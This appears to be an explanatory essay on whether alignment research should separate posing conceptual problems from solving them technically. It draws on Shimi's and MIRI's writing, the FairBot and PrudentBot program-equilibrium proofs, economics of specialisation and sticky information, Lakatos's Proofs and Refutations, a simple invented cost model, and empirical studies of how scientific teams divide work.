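# Dividing problem-posing from technical solving in alignment research

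## What posing and solving mean in alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and operate them intend. Some definitions also require a system's goals and values to match human intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes, however, that current work focuses on behaviour, because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

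Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Some of it starts with worries that nobody can yet state precisely, such as that a system might deceive its overseers or seek power that nobody meant it to have. Turning such a worry into a question that a proof or an experiment could settle is a different job from settling the question. Whether the same people should do both matters to anyone who funds, hires or organises alignment researchers.

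Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) proposed names for the two kinds of work. Conceptual alignment research clarifies confused ideas, such as deception or power-seeking, and looks for approaches to the problems this uncovers. Applied alignment research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts established fields such as deep learning. Shimi thought the field needed both, because researchers who succeeded only at conceptual work would have no way to use their understanding in time, while those who succeeded only at applied work would be good at building models but have no principled idea of what to be careful about.

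Shimi calls this clearing-up "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did much of the field's early theoretical work. Demski (2021), in *Deconfusion*, quotes MIRI's explanation of the term as, roughly, the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Writers differ on whether mathematics counts as conceptual research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can check it, and calls it conceptual when reviewers can't check it mainly by experiment or formal proof and have to rely on thinking it over. A theorem about idealised agents is therefore normal science for Carlsmith but can be conceptual research for Shimi. Shimi's wider sense is more useful for thinking about how to divide labour, because the mathematics is the part that one person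 might most easily hand to another.

### Posing a problem and solving it

Posing a problem means choosing one question from the many that a vague worry suggests, and formalising it by fixing the objects, the assumptions and the exact claim. It also means deciding which features a solution must have to bear on the original worry.

A problem is misposed when its correct solution does not give the poser what they wanted. People often fail to check for this when a problem is stated formally, because proving the theorem true or false seems to be test enough. But a true theorem can be useless to the person who wanted it. The danger is considerable in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically.

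Technical solving means producing the proof, counterexample, algorithm or experiment that answers the stated question. It can take a lot of invention. A solver may need to find an unexpected lemma, write software to check cases, or notice that the claim is false as stated. Changing the question is not strictly part of solving, although solvers are often the first to see that it needs changing.

The distinction between posing and solving differs from the one between conceptual and applied research, because conceptual and applied work each include both posing and solving. Neither distinction sorts researchers into types. In reply to a comment on the 2021 post, Shimi stressed that the conceptual–applied distinction divides research and that researchers can do both kinds.

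### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, gave an influential picture of how posing works. Muehlhauser's main example is causality. For centuries philosophers argued over how anyone could learn what causes what, and they gradually made notions such as probability and counterfactuals more precise. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer a cause from observation alone. Engineers then wrote software that makes such inferences in seconds. Muehlhauser expected the problems of "Friendly AI", an older name for alignment, to go through the same stages, each at its own pace.

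Muehlhauser also warned in the essay that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". The example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure for predicting data by weighing every computable hypothesis and favouring the simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers took it for a complete theory of how to learn from experience, but Muehlhauser held that it falls short for subtle reasons they had missed.

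Shimi objected to the picture because, by 2021, most of the field saw no hope of formalising all the relevant philosophy and then building an aligned system from the result. Shimi added that applied research produces new insights as well as implementing finished formulas. Shimi's main objection was that formalising is only a tool. Researchers need to stop being confused, and an informal argument often achieves that sooner than a formal one.

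Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Muehlhauser had proposed only to begin with fuzzy puzzles and move in a more formal direction, not to formalise all of philosophy, and that Pearl's work was a case of deconfusion. Shimi admitted to some hyperbole but pointed out that MIRI's later work on "finite factored sets" had called some of Pearl's assumptions into question, so even Pearl's work, the model case, had perhaps left something out.

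The two are closer than the exchange suggests. Both think an idea is most easily lost when researchers turn it into mathematics, but they disagree about how often researchers should do so. Shimi had already described this loss from experience in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*. A researcher who is tired of vague argument writes down an ad hoc definition and starts studying its properties, relieved to be working with something precise again. The definition then replaces the idea, and nobody checks whether the two match. Shimi admitted doing this with a definition of goal-directedness. One reply to the post recommended working through at least three quite different uses of a concept before trusting any definition of it.

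### An example: superrationality

Muehlhauser named Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality as one idea relevant to alignment that had, "for the most part", made it into mathematics. The record is detailed enough to show each act of posing separately.

It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Hofstadter's version, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory recommends it, but two players who both defect get $1 each when they could have had $3 each.

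**Choosing the question.** In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) thought the advice to defect was wrong for players who are rational enough. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting anyone, a single move to play against all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected.

Hofstadter argued that if reason alone determines the answer, every rational player must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 in different towns both get 39. Either everyone then cooperates or everyone defects, and since $57 is better than $19, a rational player cooperates. Players who reason like this, and who rely on one another to do so, are superrational, but fourteen of the friends defected.

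Hofstadter offered an argument and some examples but no theory, leaving open how alike two players must be and what each must know about the other. In the same decade, the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested treating the players as computer programs that exchange their code before they play, though he considered cooperation in this game irrational. Also in the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting another.

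This is a mathematically correct answer to the question of whether cooperation can be stable between programs that read each other's code, but it is also a good example of a misposed problem. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, note that Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it in the language of recursion theory. The two versions implement the same idea but would defect against each other.

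LaVictoire and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. A satisfactory program must be unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It must also achieve cooperation without identical code or prior agreement between the programmers.

**Solving.** Their first candidate, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if such a proof exists. FairBot is unexploitable by construction, provided the proof system proves only truths. What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious, because each one's move depends on a proof about the other's. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and write □A for "there is a proof of A" in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The argument is short:

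1. By the way FairBot works, □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ.
4. With "A ∧ B" in place of φ, Peano Arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate.

The result holds whatever languages the two programs are written in, but it depends heavily on the exact rule they follow. By the same reasoning, a program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against another program with the same rule.

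Solving the problem then led the group to re-examine the test. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though it could safely gain more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues argued by example, rather than by proof, that this is a fault. A person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Yet hardly anyone would infect their friends in return. The group's second program, PrudentBot, therefore also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, exploits the unconditional cooperator, and cannot be exploited.

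They could not meet one further requirement, which was to show that a program was optimal. According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result, Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved the FairBot theorem, also insisted on the importance of this. Patrick LaVictoire wrote down a candidate definition of optimality in September 2012, and in October noticed that the program LaVictoire was then working on failed it. The longer version of the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), shows that the obvious definition cannot work, because for any program there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program, so no program does best against every opponent. The first open problem it lists is whether a sensible definition exists.

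The word "robust" also lacks a full formal definition, though researchers have been proving theorems around it for more than a decade. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who works on the same class of games, said that robustness was still an intuitive notion that papers usually don't formalise, and that a game theorist who came to Oesterheld's conference poster found this strange.

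The formal version of Hofstadter's idea keeps cooperation in a single round, with no threat of later punishment. It also keeps the circular reasoning about reasoning, which Hofstadter believed a player could grasp all at once, and Löb's theorem shows exactly how that can happen. But LaVictoire and colleagues openly replaced his central premise, that it is enough to know the other player is equally rational. They called this premise controversial and adopted a "stronger assumption", that each player can read the other's source code perfectly.

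The formal work also left out chance. For some games, Hofstadter advised rolling a die and abiding by the result, but FairBot and PrudentBot act only on proofs. Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning and games with more than two players among the problems still open. Both versions of the paper answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

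Muehlhauser's "for the most part" thus looks right for two programs with open code, but generous for superrationality as Hofstadter meant it. Most of the twenty friends rejected the claim that an isolated player should cooperate on the basis of reason alone, and the theorem does not apply to that claim.

### Three ways to arrange the work

In a joint arrangement, the same person or a small team working closely together both poses the problem and solves it. LaVictoire's group, which developed much of the result at a MIRI workshop in 2013, is a fair example. Its members could revise a requirement as soon as a program showed it was too weak.

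In a divided arrangement, some people pose the problem and others solve it, within one organisation or across several. This requires a handoff, in which the poser gives the solver the stated problem and any explanation of it. The handoff may be a single page or months of conversation.

In an arm's-length arrangement, one person poses a problem, another solves it, and the two barely talk, as with prizes and published lists of open problems. Hofstadter had roughly this relation to the later mathematics. The theorem came some thirty years after his column, and he is not among the fifteen people thanked by name in each of the paper's two versions. MIRI's history doesn't mention anyone asking him whether reading an opponent's code was an acceptable substitute for knowing that the opponent is rational.

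A single case cannot show which arrangement works best for conceptual alignment research, or under what conditions. The joint team produced a theorem and repaired its own test along the way, but it got its question from the earlier arm's-length step.

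## Theoretical reasons to divide the work or keep it together

Dividing work helps when people get better at a task by doing more of it. It stops helping when the effort of combining their work outweighs the benefit of the extra skill. Economists have analyzed this trade-off for work in general. The case for letting the same people pose and solve problems comes mostly from studies of engineering and from the philosophy of mathematics, where a problem often changes while someone is solving it.

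### What specialists gain

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits specialisation. The economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, replied that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it sooner. In their model, making a product requires a whole range of tasks, and a team of n equally able people splits the range evenly. The larger the team, the fewer tasks each member has and the more skill each acquires at them. But shirking, bargaining and misunderstanding also grow with the team. Net output per member is

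y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

Here H is general knowledge, A is the level of technology, and θ measures the return to specialising. The cost of coordination depends on λ, which sets its level, and β, which sets how fast it grows. If β is larger than θ, output per member is highest when

n = (θ·A·H^γ / β·λ)^(1/(β−θ))

At the best team size, a slight increase in size raises cost per member by as much as it raises output per member. More knowledge makes the best team larger, and higher coordination costs make it smaller. If β − θ = 1, for example, halving λ doubles the best team size.

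Becker and Murphy note that most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would otherwise have to take the child to several doctors. They add that specialists do treat childhood cancers and liver diseases, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat. A vague worry about AI is somewhat like an undiagnosed illness, since nobody can yet tell which specialist should handle it. This suggests that a generalist should pose the problem and a specialist should solve it.

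Law and economics is an example that favors keeping the work together. Training one person in both subjects can reduce the need for economists and lawyers to coordinate, and a growning number of people do train in both. Fewer health economists take a medical degree, because it costs much more than a law degree. By the same reasoning, a philosopher should probably learn the logic a problem requires if that takes a term, but find a logician if it would take ten years.

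Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) is about who should learn what. Workers in Garicano's model learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to an expert. In a simplified version, each worker meets one problem a day and cannot solve a share p of them, and the expert spends t days on each question. One expert can then serve 1/(p·t) workers, which is 20 if p is 0.1 and t is half a day. If the workers learned to solve another kind of problem, which makes up a share q of those they meet, this would save q·t days of the expert's time per worker per day, but every worker would have to put in the effort of learning, c. It is worth doing only if the time saved is worth more than c, so problems that are rare and hard to learn go to the expert. For example, a researcher worried about deceptive AI may need Löb's theorem only once in a career, and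 could ask a logician, who may use it every month.

Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that organising problem-solving this way raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. They fitted a model of this kind to data on lawyers' earnings and firms, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right.

Neither theory allows for the possibility that a problem is badly posed. In Garicano's model, an expert either knows the answer or doesn't, and a correct answer is always what the worker wanted. Becker and Murphy treat all tasks as equally dependent on one another, so their model gives the number of specialists but not which tasks each should do.

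### What a handoff leaves out

Where to divide the work matters a great deal if some knowledge is expensive to move. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, called such knowledge "sticky". In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), he defined stickiness as the extra expense of getting a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use.

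Information can be "sticky", or hard to transfer, because its holder cannot put it into words or because there is so much of it that nobody can tell which part matters. A scientist told the sociologist Harry Collins that someone copying another laboratory's gravity-wave detector might miss a critical detail of how the sensors were glued. The builder might forget to mention, for example, that the technician always weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*. Transfers are costly even between willing partners. The economist David Teece studied 26 international technology transfers and found that moving the know-how took between 2% and 59% of a project's total cost, averaging 19%.

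Marcie Tyre and von Hippel studied the problem in 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers' laboratory was two or three hours by car from the factory, yet the work moved between the two sites about twice per breakdown on average, and as many as seven times. The engineers could easily have carried any single fact they needed back to the laboratory, but they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had tried things out in the factory.

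A poser, too, may not see that the requirements are too weak until there is a solution to examine. LaVictoire's group saw this about their own requirements only once they had FairBot. If they had sent those requirements to an outside logician, FairBot would have been a complete and correct answer.

Mathematical problems are easier to hand to someone else than problems with machinery. Von Hippel cites the economist Richard Nelson's observation that professionals develop a shared way of describing general knowledge, which makes it easier to pass on. A mathematician can read a well-stated conjecture from a stranger and start work the same day. But the reason somebody wanted the conjecture settled is still hard to convey, and the solver needs it to judge whether a slightly different theorem would do.

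Instead of putting everyone in one place, a project can have people go back and forth, as the engineers did, or divide the job at a better point. Two firms designing an aircraft will manage well if one designs the body and the other the engine, but badly if one designs the front half of both and the other the back half. Posing and solving a problem are more like the front and back halves when a concept is new, because changing the definition can invalidate the proof, and a failed proof can lead people to change the definition.

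People can also spend money to make information less sticky. Chip makers used to design custom circuits to a customer's specification, build an expensive prototype, and start again if it was wrong. Later they put their knowledge of manufacturing limits into design software and let customers design the circuits themselves. Packaging the makers' knowledge made sense because every customer needed the same knowledge but had a different application. Proof techniques resemble the makers' knowledge, and worries about AI resemble the customers' applications. If the analogy holds, teaching posers some technique and giving them good tools will often help more than asking them for longer problem statements.

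In a later paper, *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel granted that people who solve many problems of one type get better at it, which favours specialists. But he argued that sticky information favours giving the work to the people who will use the result, and that so do agency costs, which arise when one party relies on another whose interests differ.

### Needs and solutions found together

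In *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, von Hippel and von Krogh (2016) doubted that someone has to state a problem before anyone solves it, which even going back and forth between the two assumes. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was waiting at customs with two heavy suitcases when he saw a worker effortlessly rolling a machine on a wheeled skid. He told his wife that luggage needed this, and back at work he fixed casters to a suitcase. Sadow recognised the need and the solution together, without first setting himself the problem of heavy luggage. Von Hippel and von Krogh call such a match a viable need–solution pair if its benefit at least equals its cost.

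Choosing the problem before looking for solutions can rule out the best combination of problem and solution. A firm that asks for a cheaper way to make chemical X will not learn that a different production process could do without chemical X. Supplying more background does not fix this, because which background is relevant depends on the solution. For example, someone whose car won't start on the way to a meeting cannot know whether they need details of the engine or a train timetable until they decide whether to repair the car or travel another way. This is a serious difficulty for any division of the work in which the person posing the problem writes everything down at the start.

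People who know both the need and the available techniques can easily test in their heads whether a technique meets a need. Von Hippel and von Krogh point to programmers who improve software they use themselves. But they also accept that a fixed problem statement helps coordinate people, and that stating the problem first may well be most efficient when only a few needs could lead to a workable solution. They give only illustrative examples, so it is unknown how often people solve problems by matching needs and techniques this way.

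A further reason for caution in conceptual research is that a researcher who matches a favourite technique to a worry can't test the match as quickly as an inventor can test whether a wheeled suitcase rolls. The match may be the trap that Shimi described, in which people accept a definition because it is pleasant to work with.

### Proofs that change the question

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) described in detail how solving a mathematical problem can change what the problem is. The paper is a classroom dialogue, with the real history in footnotes, about a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. Leonhard Euler wanted a way to classify these solids, and in 1750 he noticed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, seemed always to be 2 (V − E + F = 2). A cube, for example,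 has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher in the dialogue offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes one face and nothing else, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged.
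3. Take the triangles away one by one. Each removal takes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and again the total stays the same.
4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The pupils immediately challenge the proof. Taking a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edge or corner, so step 3 is false as stated. This is a flaw in the proof, but the formula still holds for the cube. Then a pupil proposes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, so the formula itself is in doubt.

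Another pupil defends the formula by redefining a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge form a single surface but give 3, so the pupil adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. A picture frame satisfies that rule but gives 0, so the pupil adds a condition about cross-sections. A classmate complains that the old concept seems to have "as many 'hidden' clauses as there are counterexamples". The footnotes show that real mathematicians proposed these definitions for the same purpose. One of them, Richard Baltzer, came close to making the formula true by definition when he suggested in 1860 that solids that break it should not count as genuine polyhedra.

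Lakatos's teacher calls this "monsterbarring" and objects that each repair deals only with the latest counterexample. The better method is to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. Cauchy's first step is to remove a face and stretch the rest of the polyhedron flat. This works only for some polyhedra, so the theorem should be about those. Nobody would have picked out that class of solids without the proof. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's summary, in which the improved conjecture replaces the original and its most important new feature is a concept that came out of the proof.

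If Lakatos is right, the person working on the proof is often the first to have the information needed to restate the problem. This is a strong reason to keep posing and solving close together, but the history in his footnotes doesn't show one person doing both. Euler posed the question, and Cauchy supplied the proof some sixty years later. A year after Cauchy published, Simon Lhuilier reported the hollow cube, an idea he got from clear crystals with opaque ones inside them in a friend's mineral collection. Lakatos remarks that Cauchy could not imagine a polyhedron that was not topologically a sphere. Lhuilier, an outsider who knew of the crystals, was better placed to find the fault in the proof.

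The scattered arrangement was also very slow. Johann Hessel rediscovered the hollow cube twenty years after Lhuilier, and in 1858 Louis Poinsot still did not know about the picture frame, which Lhuilier had published about 45 years earlier. So the case is better evidence for frequent contact between posers, solvers and critics than for having one person do all the work.

Lakatos's example is also a single case, which he tidied up to bring out the logic. The 2009 post agrees with his emphasis on dialogue, but denies that his method fits its author's own discussions about how to generalise the idea of a smooth space.

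### A small model of the choice

These arguments support opposite conclusions, and simple arithmetic helps show when each is stronger. The following model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Stating a problem takes *a* weeks and solving it takes *b* weeks. A specialist solves it *s* times faster, but each handoff adds *h* weeks. In each round, the statement is wrong with probability *r*, and the work then starts again from a new statement. Joint workers notice the mistake after a fraction *f* of the solving time, whereas in the divided arrangement nobody notices until the specialist has finished.

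On average there are r/(1−r) failed rounds before a successful one. Joint workers spend a + fb on each failed round and a + b on the last, so their expected time is

a + b + (a + fb)·r/(1−r)

In the divided arrangement every round costs the same, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−r), which gives

(a + h + b/s)/(1−r)

Let a = 2, b = 10, s = 2, h = 2 and f = 0.2. The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that the poser and specialist keep talking during the work and notice a mistake after the same fraction f of the specialist's solving time.

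| Chance that a statement is wrong (r) | Joint | Divided, mistake noticed at the end | Divided, mistake noticed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 weeks | 11.25 weeks | 10.25 weeks |
| 0.375 | 14.4 weeks | 14.4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 0.8 | 28 weeks | 45 weeks | 29 weeks |

When most statements are sound, the specialist's speed more than pays for the handoff. When four in five are wrong, the specialist spends most of the time carefully answering questions that nobody should have asked. The joint arrangement and the ordinary divided one take equally long when

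r = (b − b/s − h) / (b − fb)

which here is 3/8, or 0.375. The top of the fraction is the solving time that the specialist saves, less the handoff. The bottom is the solving time that joint workers save by abandoning a bad question early. The time it takes to state the problem drops out, because both arrangements pay it in every round.

The result depends on the other numbers. A handoff of five weeks would cancel the specialist's advantage, so dividing the work would never be better. A much faster specialist would raise the break-even point, and AI that solved problems in almost no time would push it towards 1. If joint workers were no quicker than anyone else to notice a mistake, they would have no advantage, and dividing the work would be better at every value of r.

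Noticing mistakes in the problem statement early therefore matters more than who does the solving. If posers and solvers talk regularly, dividing the work remains better until r reaches 0.75, although the advantage shrinks if the conversations take much time. An arm's-length arrangement gives up this early detection, so it suits problems that are very likely to be stated correctly.

Nobody has measured r for conceptual alignment research. The superrationality problem was restated at least twice after Howard and McAfee first solved a version of it, which suggests that r is high for new concepts. The value of r should fall as a concept matures. The model holds r constant from round to round, so it overstates the harm from repeated failure when people learn from their mistakes.

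The model also assumes a single solver. Ten people who work on a published problem at the same time may finish much sooner than one, but a misposed problem wastes the work of all ten. The model also leaves out credit and motivation. A specialist who earns a prize or a publication by answering the stated question has little reason to report that it is the wrong one. Becker and Murphy count this kind of conflict of interest among the costs of coordination. People who choose their own questions may work harder on them, but they may also choose questions that suit their skills over ones that matter.

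The model's most serious omission is the error that nobody notices. In the model, every bad statement is discovered by the end of the round, but in practice a true theorem about the wrong concept can go unchallenged for years. Working jointly does not clearly protect against this better than dividing the work, because the people who wrote the definition also judge whether it fits. A separate solver sees the definition afresh, but can compare it with the original worry only if the poser has explained that worry.

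## What studies of research teams have measured

In the cost model, the choice between joint and divided work depends mainly on how often a problem statement is wrong and how soon somebody notices. Studies of scientific teams seem to have measured neither, but they have measured related things, such as who conceives a study and who carries it out, whether colleagues work in the same city, and what happens to an idea when a stranger carries it out. Most of the evidence comes from teams that formed on their own. Scientists choose collaborators to suit the problem, so a difference in results may come from the problem rather than from how the team divided the work.

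### Who thinks and who does

Many journals require authors to state what each of them contributed. In *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann compared such statements for 12,964 articles in a range of fields. In larger teams, a larger share of members specialised in one or a few activities. But the share of specialists stopped rising at around 30%, once teams reached 15 members, and the share of generalists, who did a bit of everything, settled at around 18% once teams reached ten.

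Members of small teams shared conceptual work, such as designing the study, more widely than empirical work, while in larger teams a few people designed the study and many carried it out. If groups doing conceptual alignment research resemble other small teams, most of their members will help pose the problem, regardless of who solves it.

Interdisciplinary teams divided the work more. But Haeussler and Sauermann found that teams pairing an engineer with a biologist divide their work very differently from teams of bioengineers. Becker and Murphy described the same choice in law and economics, between pairing specialists and training one person in both subjects.

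Contribution statements depend on what authors choose to report, often through one senior author, and only some journals ask for them. In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) looked for traces that authors leave unintentionally. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists mostly write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define abbreviations, called macros, for symbols they use often. They tend to reuse these macros in later papers. If a joint paper contains a macro that one of its authors has used before, Pei and colleagues count that author as a likely contributor to the passage. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, for example, 8 macros matched Huber's earlier papers and 40 matched Lindner's, so Pei and colleagues credited Huber with a sixth of the writing and Lindner with the rest.

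The study applied the method to 1.6 million papers and could estimate contributions for 730,914 of them. It also compared contributions across sections in 411,808 papers from 1994 to 2020. First authors, usually junior, concentrated on technical sections such as methods, experiments and results. Last authors, usually senior, concentrated on the introduction, discussion and acknowledgements, although few people would consider acknowledgements conceptual work.

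All these differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even small ones would be. The measure also describes how each author divided their own effort, not who wrote most of a section. Suppose a first author contributes 40 macros, 8 of them in the introduction, and a last author contributes 10, 4 of them in the introduction. The last author puts 40% of their effort into the introduction and the first author only 20%, yet the first author writes twice as much of it. This could easily be typical, since Pei and colleagues found that first authors contribute most overall.

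The method does reasonably well at identifying who wrote a paper. Compared with 469 self-reported contributions, it had a precision of 0.87, meaning 87% of the people it identified as writers said they had written. Its recall was 0.71, so it missed 29% of the people who said they had written. Pei and colleagues also compared its rankings with 14 records of authors' work from the editing histories of two papers and found a rank correlation of 0.6.

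These checks test who did the writing, not who had the ideas. The method also has a known bias against newcomers. First-time authors have no earlier macros to match, so it may underestimate their contributions and overestimate those of senior authors with long records. A doctoral student who chose the question and proved the theorem might go undetected, while a supervisor whose macros the student had borrowed got the credit. Since a supervisor may well rewrite the introduction once the results are in, even a perfect record of who wrote it would not settle who posed the problem. The macros are decent evidence that different people tend to do the technical and the conceptual *writing* in the fields closest to conceptual alignment research. They don't show whether those teams would have done better to share both tasks.

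### Flat and hierarchical teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, did compare teams' results. They took 89,575 self-reports of authors' activities from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*, and checked which of the 25 commonest activities tended to go together in the same person. One cluster, which they call leading, consists of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. Another, direct support, includes collecting, performing and analysing. Indirect support includes commenting, discussing and editing. The lead ratio of a paper is

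L = (number of authors who do any leading) / (number of authors)

The ratio of leaders to team members is 0.2 for a team of five with one leader, and 1 for a "flat" team, in which everyone leads. The average in the self-reports was about 0.4.

Most papers lack such a statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict who had led the work, using signs such as an author's career so far and how much the paper's references overlap with those in the author's earlier work. The model's precision and recall were both about 0.79, and its estimates of the lead ratio correlated at 0.66 with the reported ratios. They applied it to 16,397,750 papers published between 1950 and 2015.

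Flat teams were more likely to write papers in the top tenth for novelty, which here means linking topics that rarely appear together. They were also less likely to develop existing ideas. For this Xu and colleagues used an index based on later citations:

D = (n_b − n_f) / (n_f + n_b + n_r)

Here n_f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_b is the number that cite both, and n_r is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is −0.4. A negative D suggests the paper displaced the work it drew on, while a positive D suggests it extended that work.

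Hierarchical teams got more citations than flat teams in the first ten years but fewer after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting authors published more in flat ones. Science has become more hierarchical. The share of teams with a lead ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, and from 48% to 75% among publicly funded papers.

The size of the effects is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues report that adding the lead ratio to a model with other factors increases the variance explained by 167% for the development index, 121% for short-term citations and 17% for novelty. A large relative increase can still be small in absolute terms if the other factors explained little to begin with. The supplement also describes these effects in the direction that applies to hierarchy, such as "decreased novelty", although a higher lead ratio means a flatter team.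 This is probably a wording error, because the main paper is clear about the direction.

The comparison is more careful than most because it follows the same scientists from one team to another and controls for field, team size, career age and funding. This addresses the worry that inventive people prefer flat teams, but the same person may still build different teams for different problems. A scientist may talk over a half-formed idea with two equals, and later hire four people to carry out a settled plan. The flat team's paper would then be more novel because of the idea rather than the team's structure. Xu and colleagues say that the causality "remains unclear".

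A more basic difficulty is that leading isn't the same as posing, so the lead ratio can be high when different people pose and solve the problem, and low when one person does both. If one researcher poses a problem, another solves it, and they write the paper together, the ratio is 1, the flattest possible, because writing counts as leading. If one scientist chooses the question and works out the answer while three assistants collect data, the ratio is 0.25.

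The data also come mainly from laboratory science. About two-thirds of the self-reports are from *PLOS ONE*, and the list of supporting activities includes "purify" but nothing like proving a theorem. The larger dataset excludes single-author papers, the clearest cases of one person doing both jobs. Still, if the finding is causal, a technical specialist who also helps interpret and write up the result will tend to be part of more original work than one who only supplies the calculation. But a paper can combine topics in a new way and still address the wrong question, and no citation index measures whether a result resolved the concern that prompted it.

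### Uncertain work and distant colleagues

The cost model predicts that overlap between posers and solvers should help most when a problem is likely to change along the way. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015), in *Organizational design of University laboratories*, come closest to testing this. They combined a survey of Japanese biology professors with publication data to study how laboratory heads and members, such as junior staff and doctoral students, shared the work. The heads generally acted as managers, but laboratories doing basic research were more productive when heads and members overlapped substantially in what they did, while those doing applied research were more productive when tasks were rigidly separated.

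*Adaptating Organization in Science*, a working paper, looks at planning, execution and writing separately and attributes the difference between basic and applied research teams to predictability. Basic research is exploratory, so the initial plan often needs changing, and it helps if the planners also see how the work is going. Applied research is more predictable, so a team leader can plan it and leave the execution and writing to others.

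This fits the model well, and it suits the question better than the lead ratio because it addresses planning and execution directly. But it is a single snapshot of laboratories that had chosen their own arrangements, and a head with able students may join them at the bench because the work is going well. Shibayama and colleagues also warn that the most productive way to share tasks may conflict with training future scientists. A student who only executes may publish a lot and never learn to pose a problem, which would be a serious loss in a field where few people have experience posing them.

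Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Across fields, periods and team sizes, teams spread over several cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Members of remote teams were also less likely to work together on conceiving ideas and designing research when the knowledge involved was tacit (hard to put into words).

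This is what we would expect from von Hippel's account of sticky information. But working in different cities is only a rough proxy for dividing the work, because collaborators may talk every day across continents or have a strict handoff within one building. Scientists may also look for a distant partner only after they have finished the conceptual work and know what they need.

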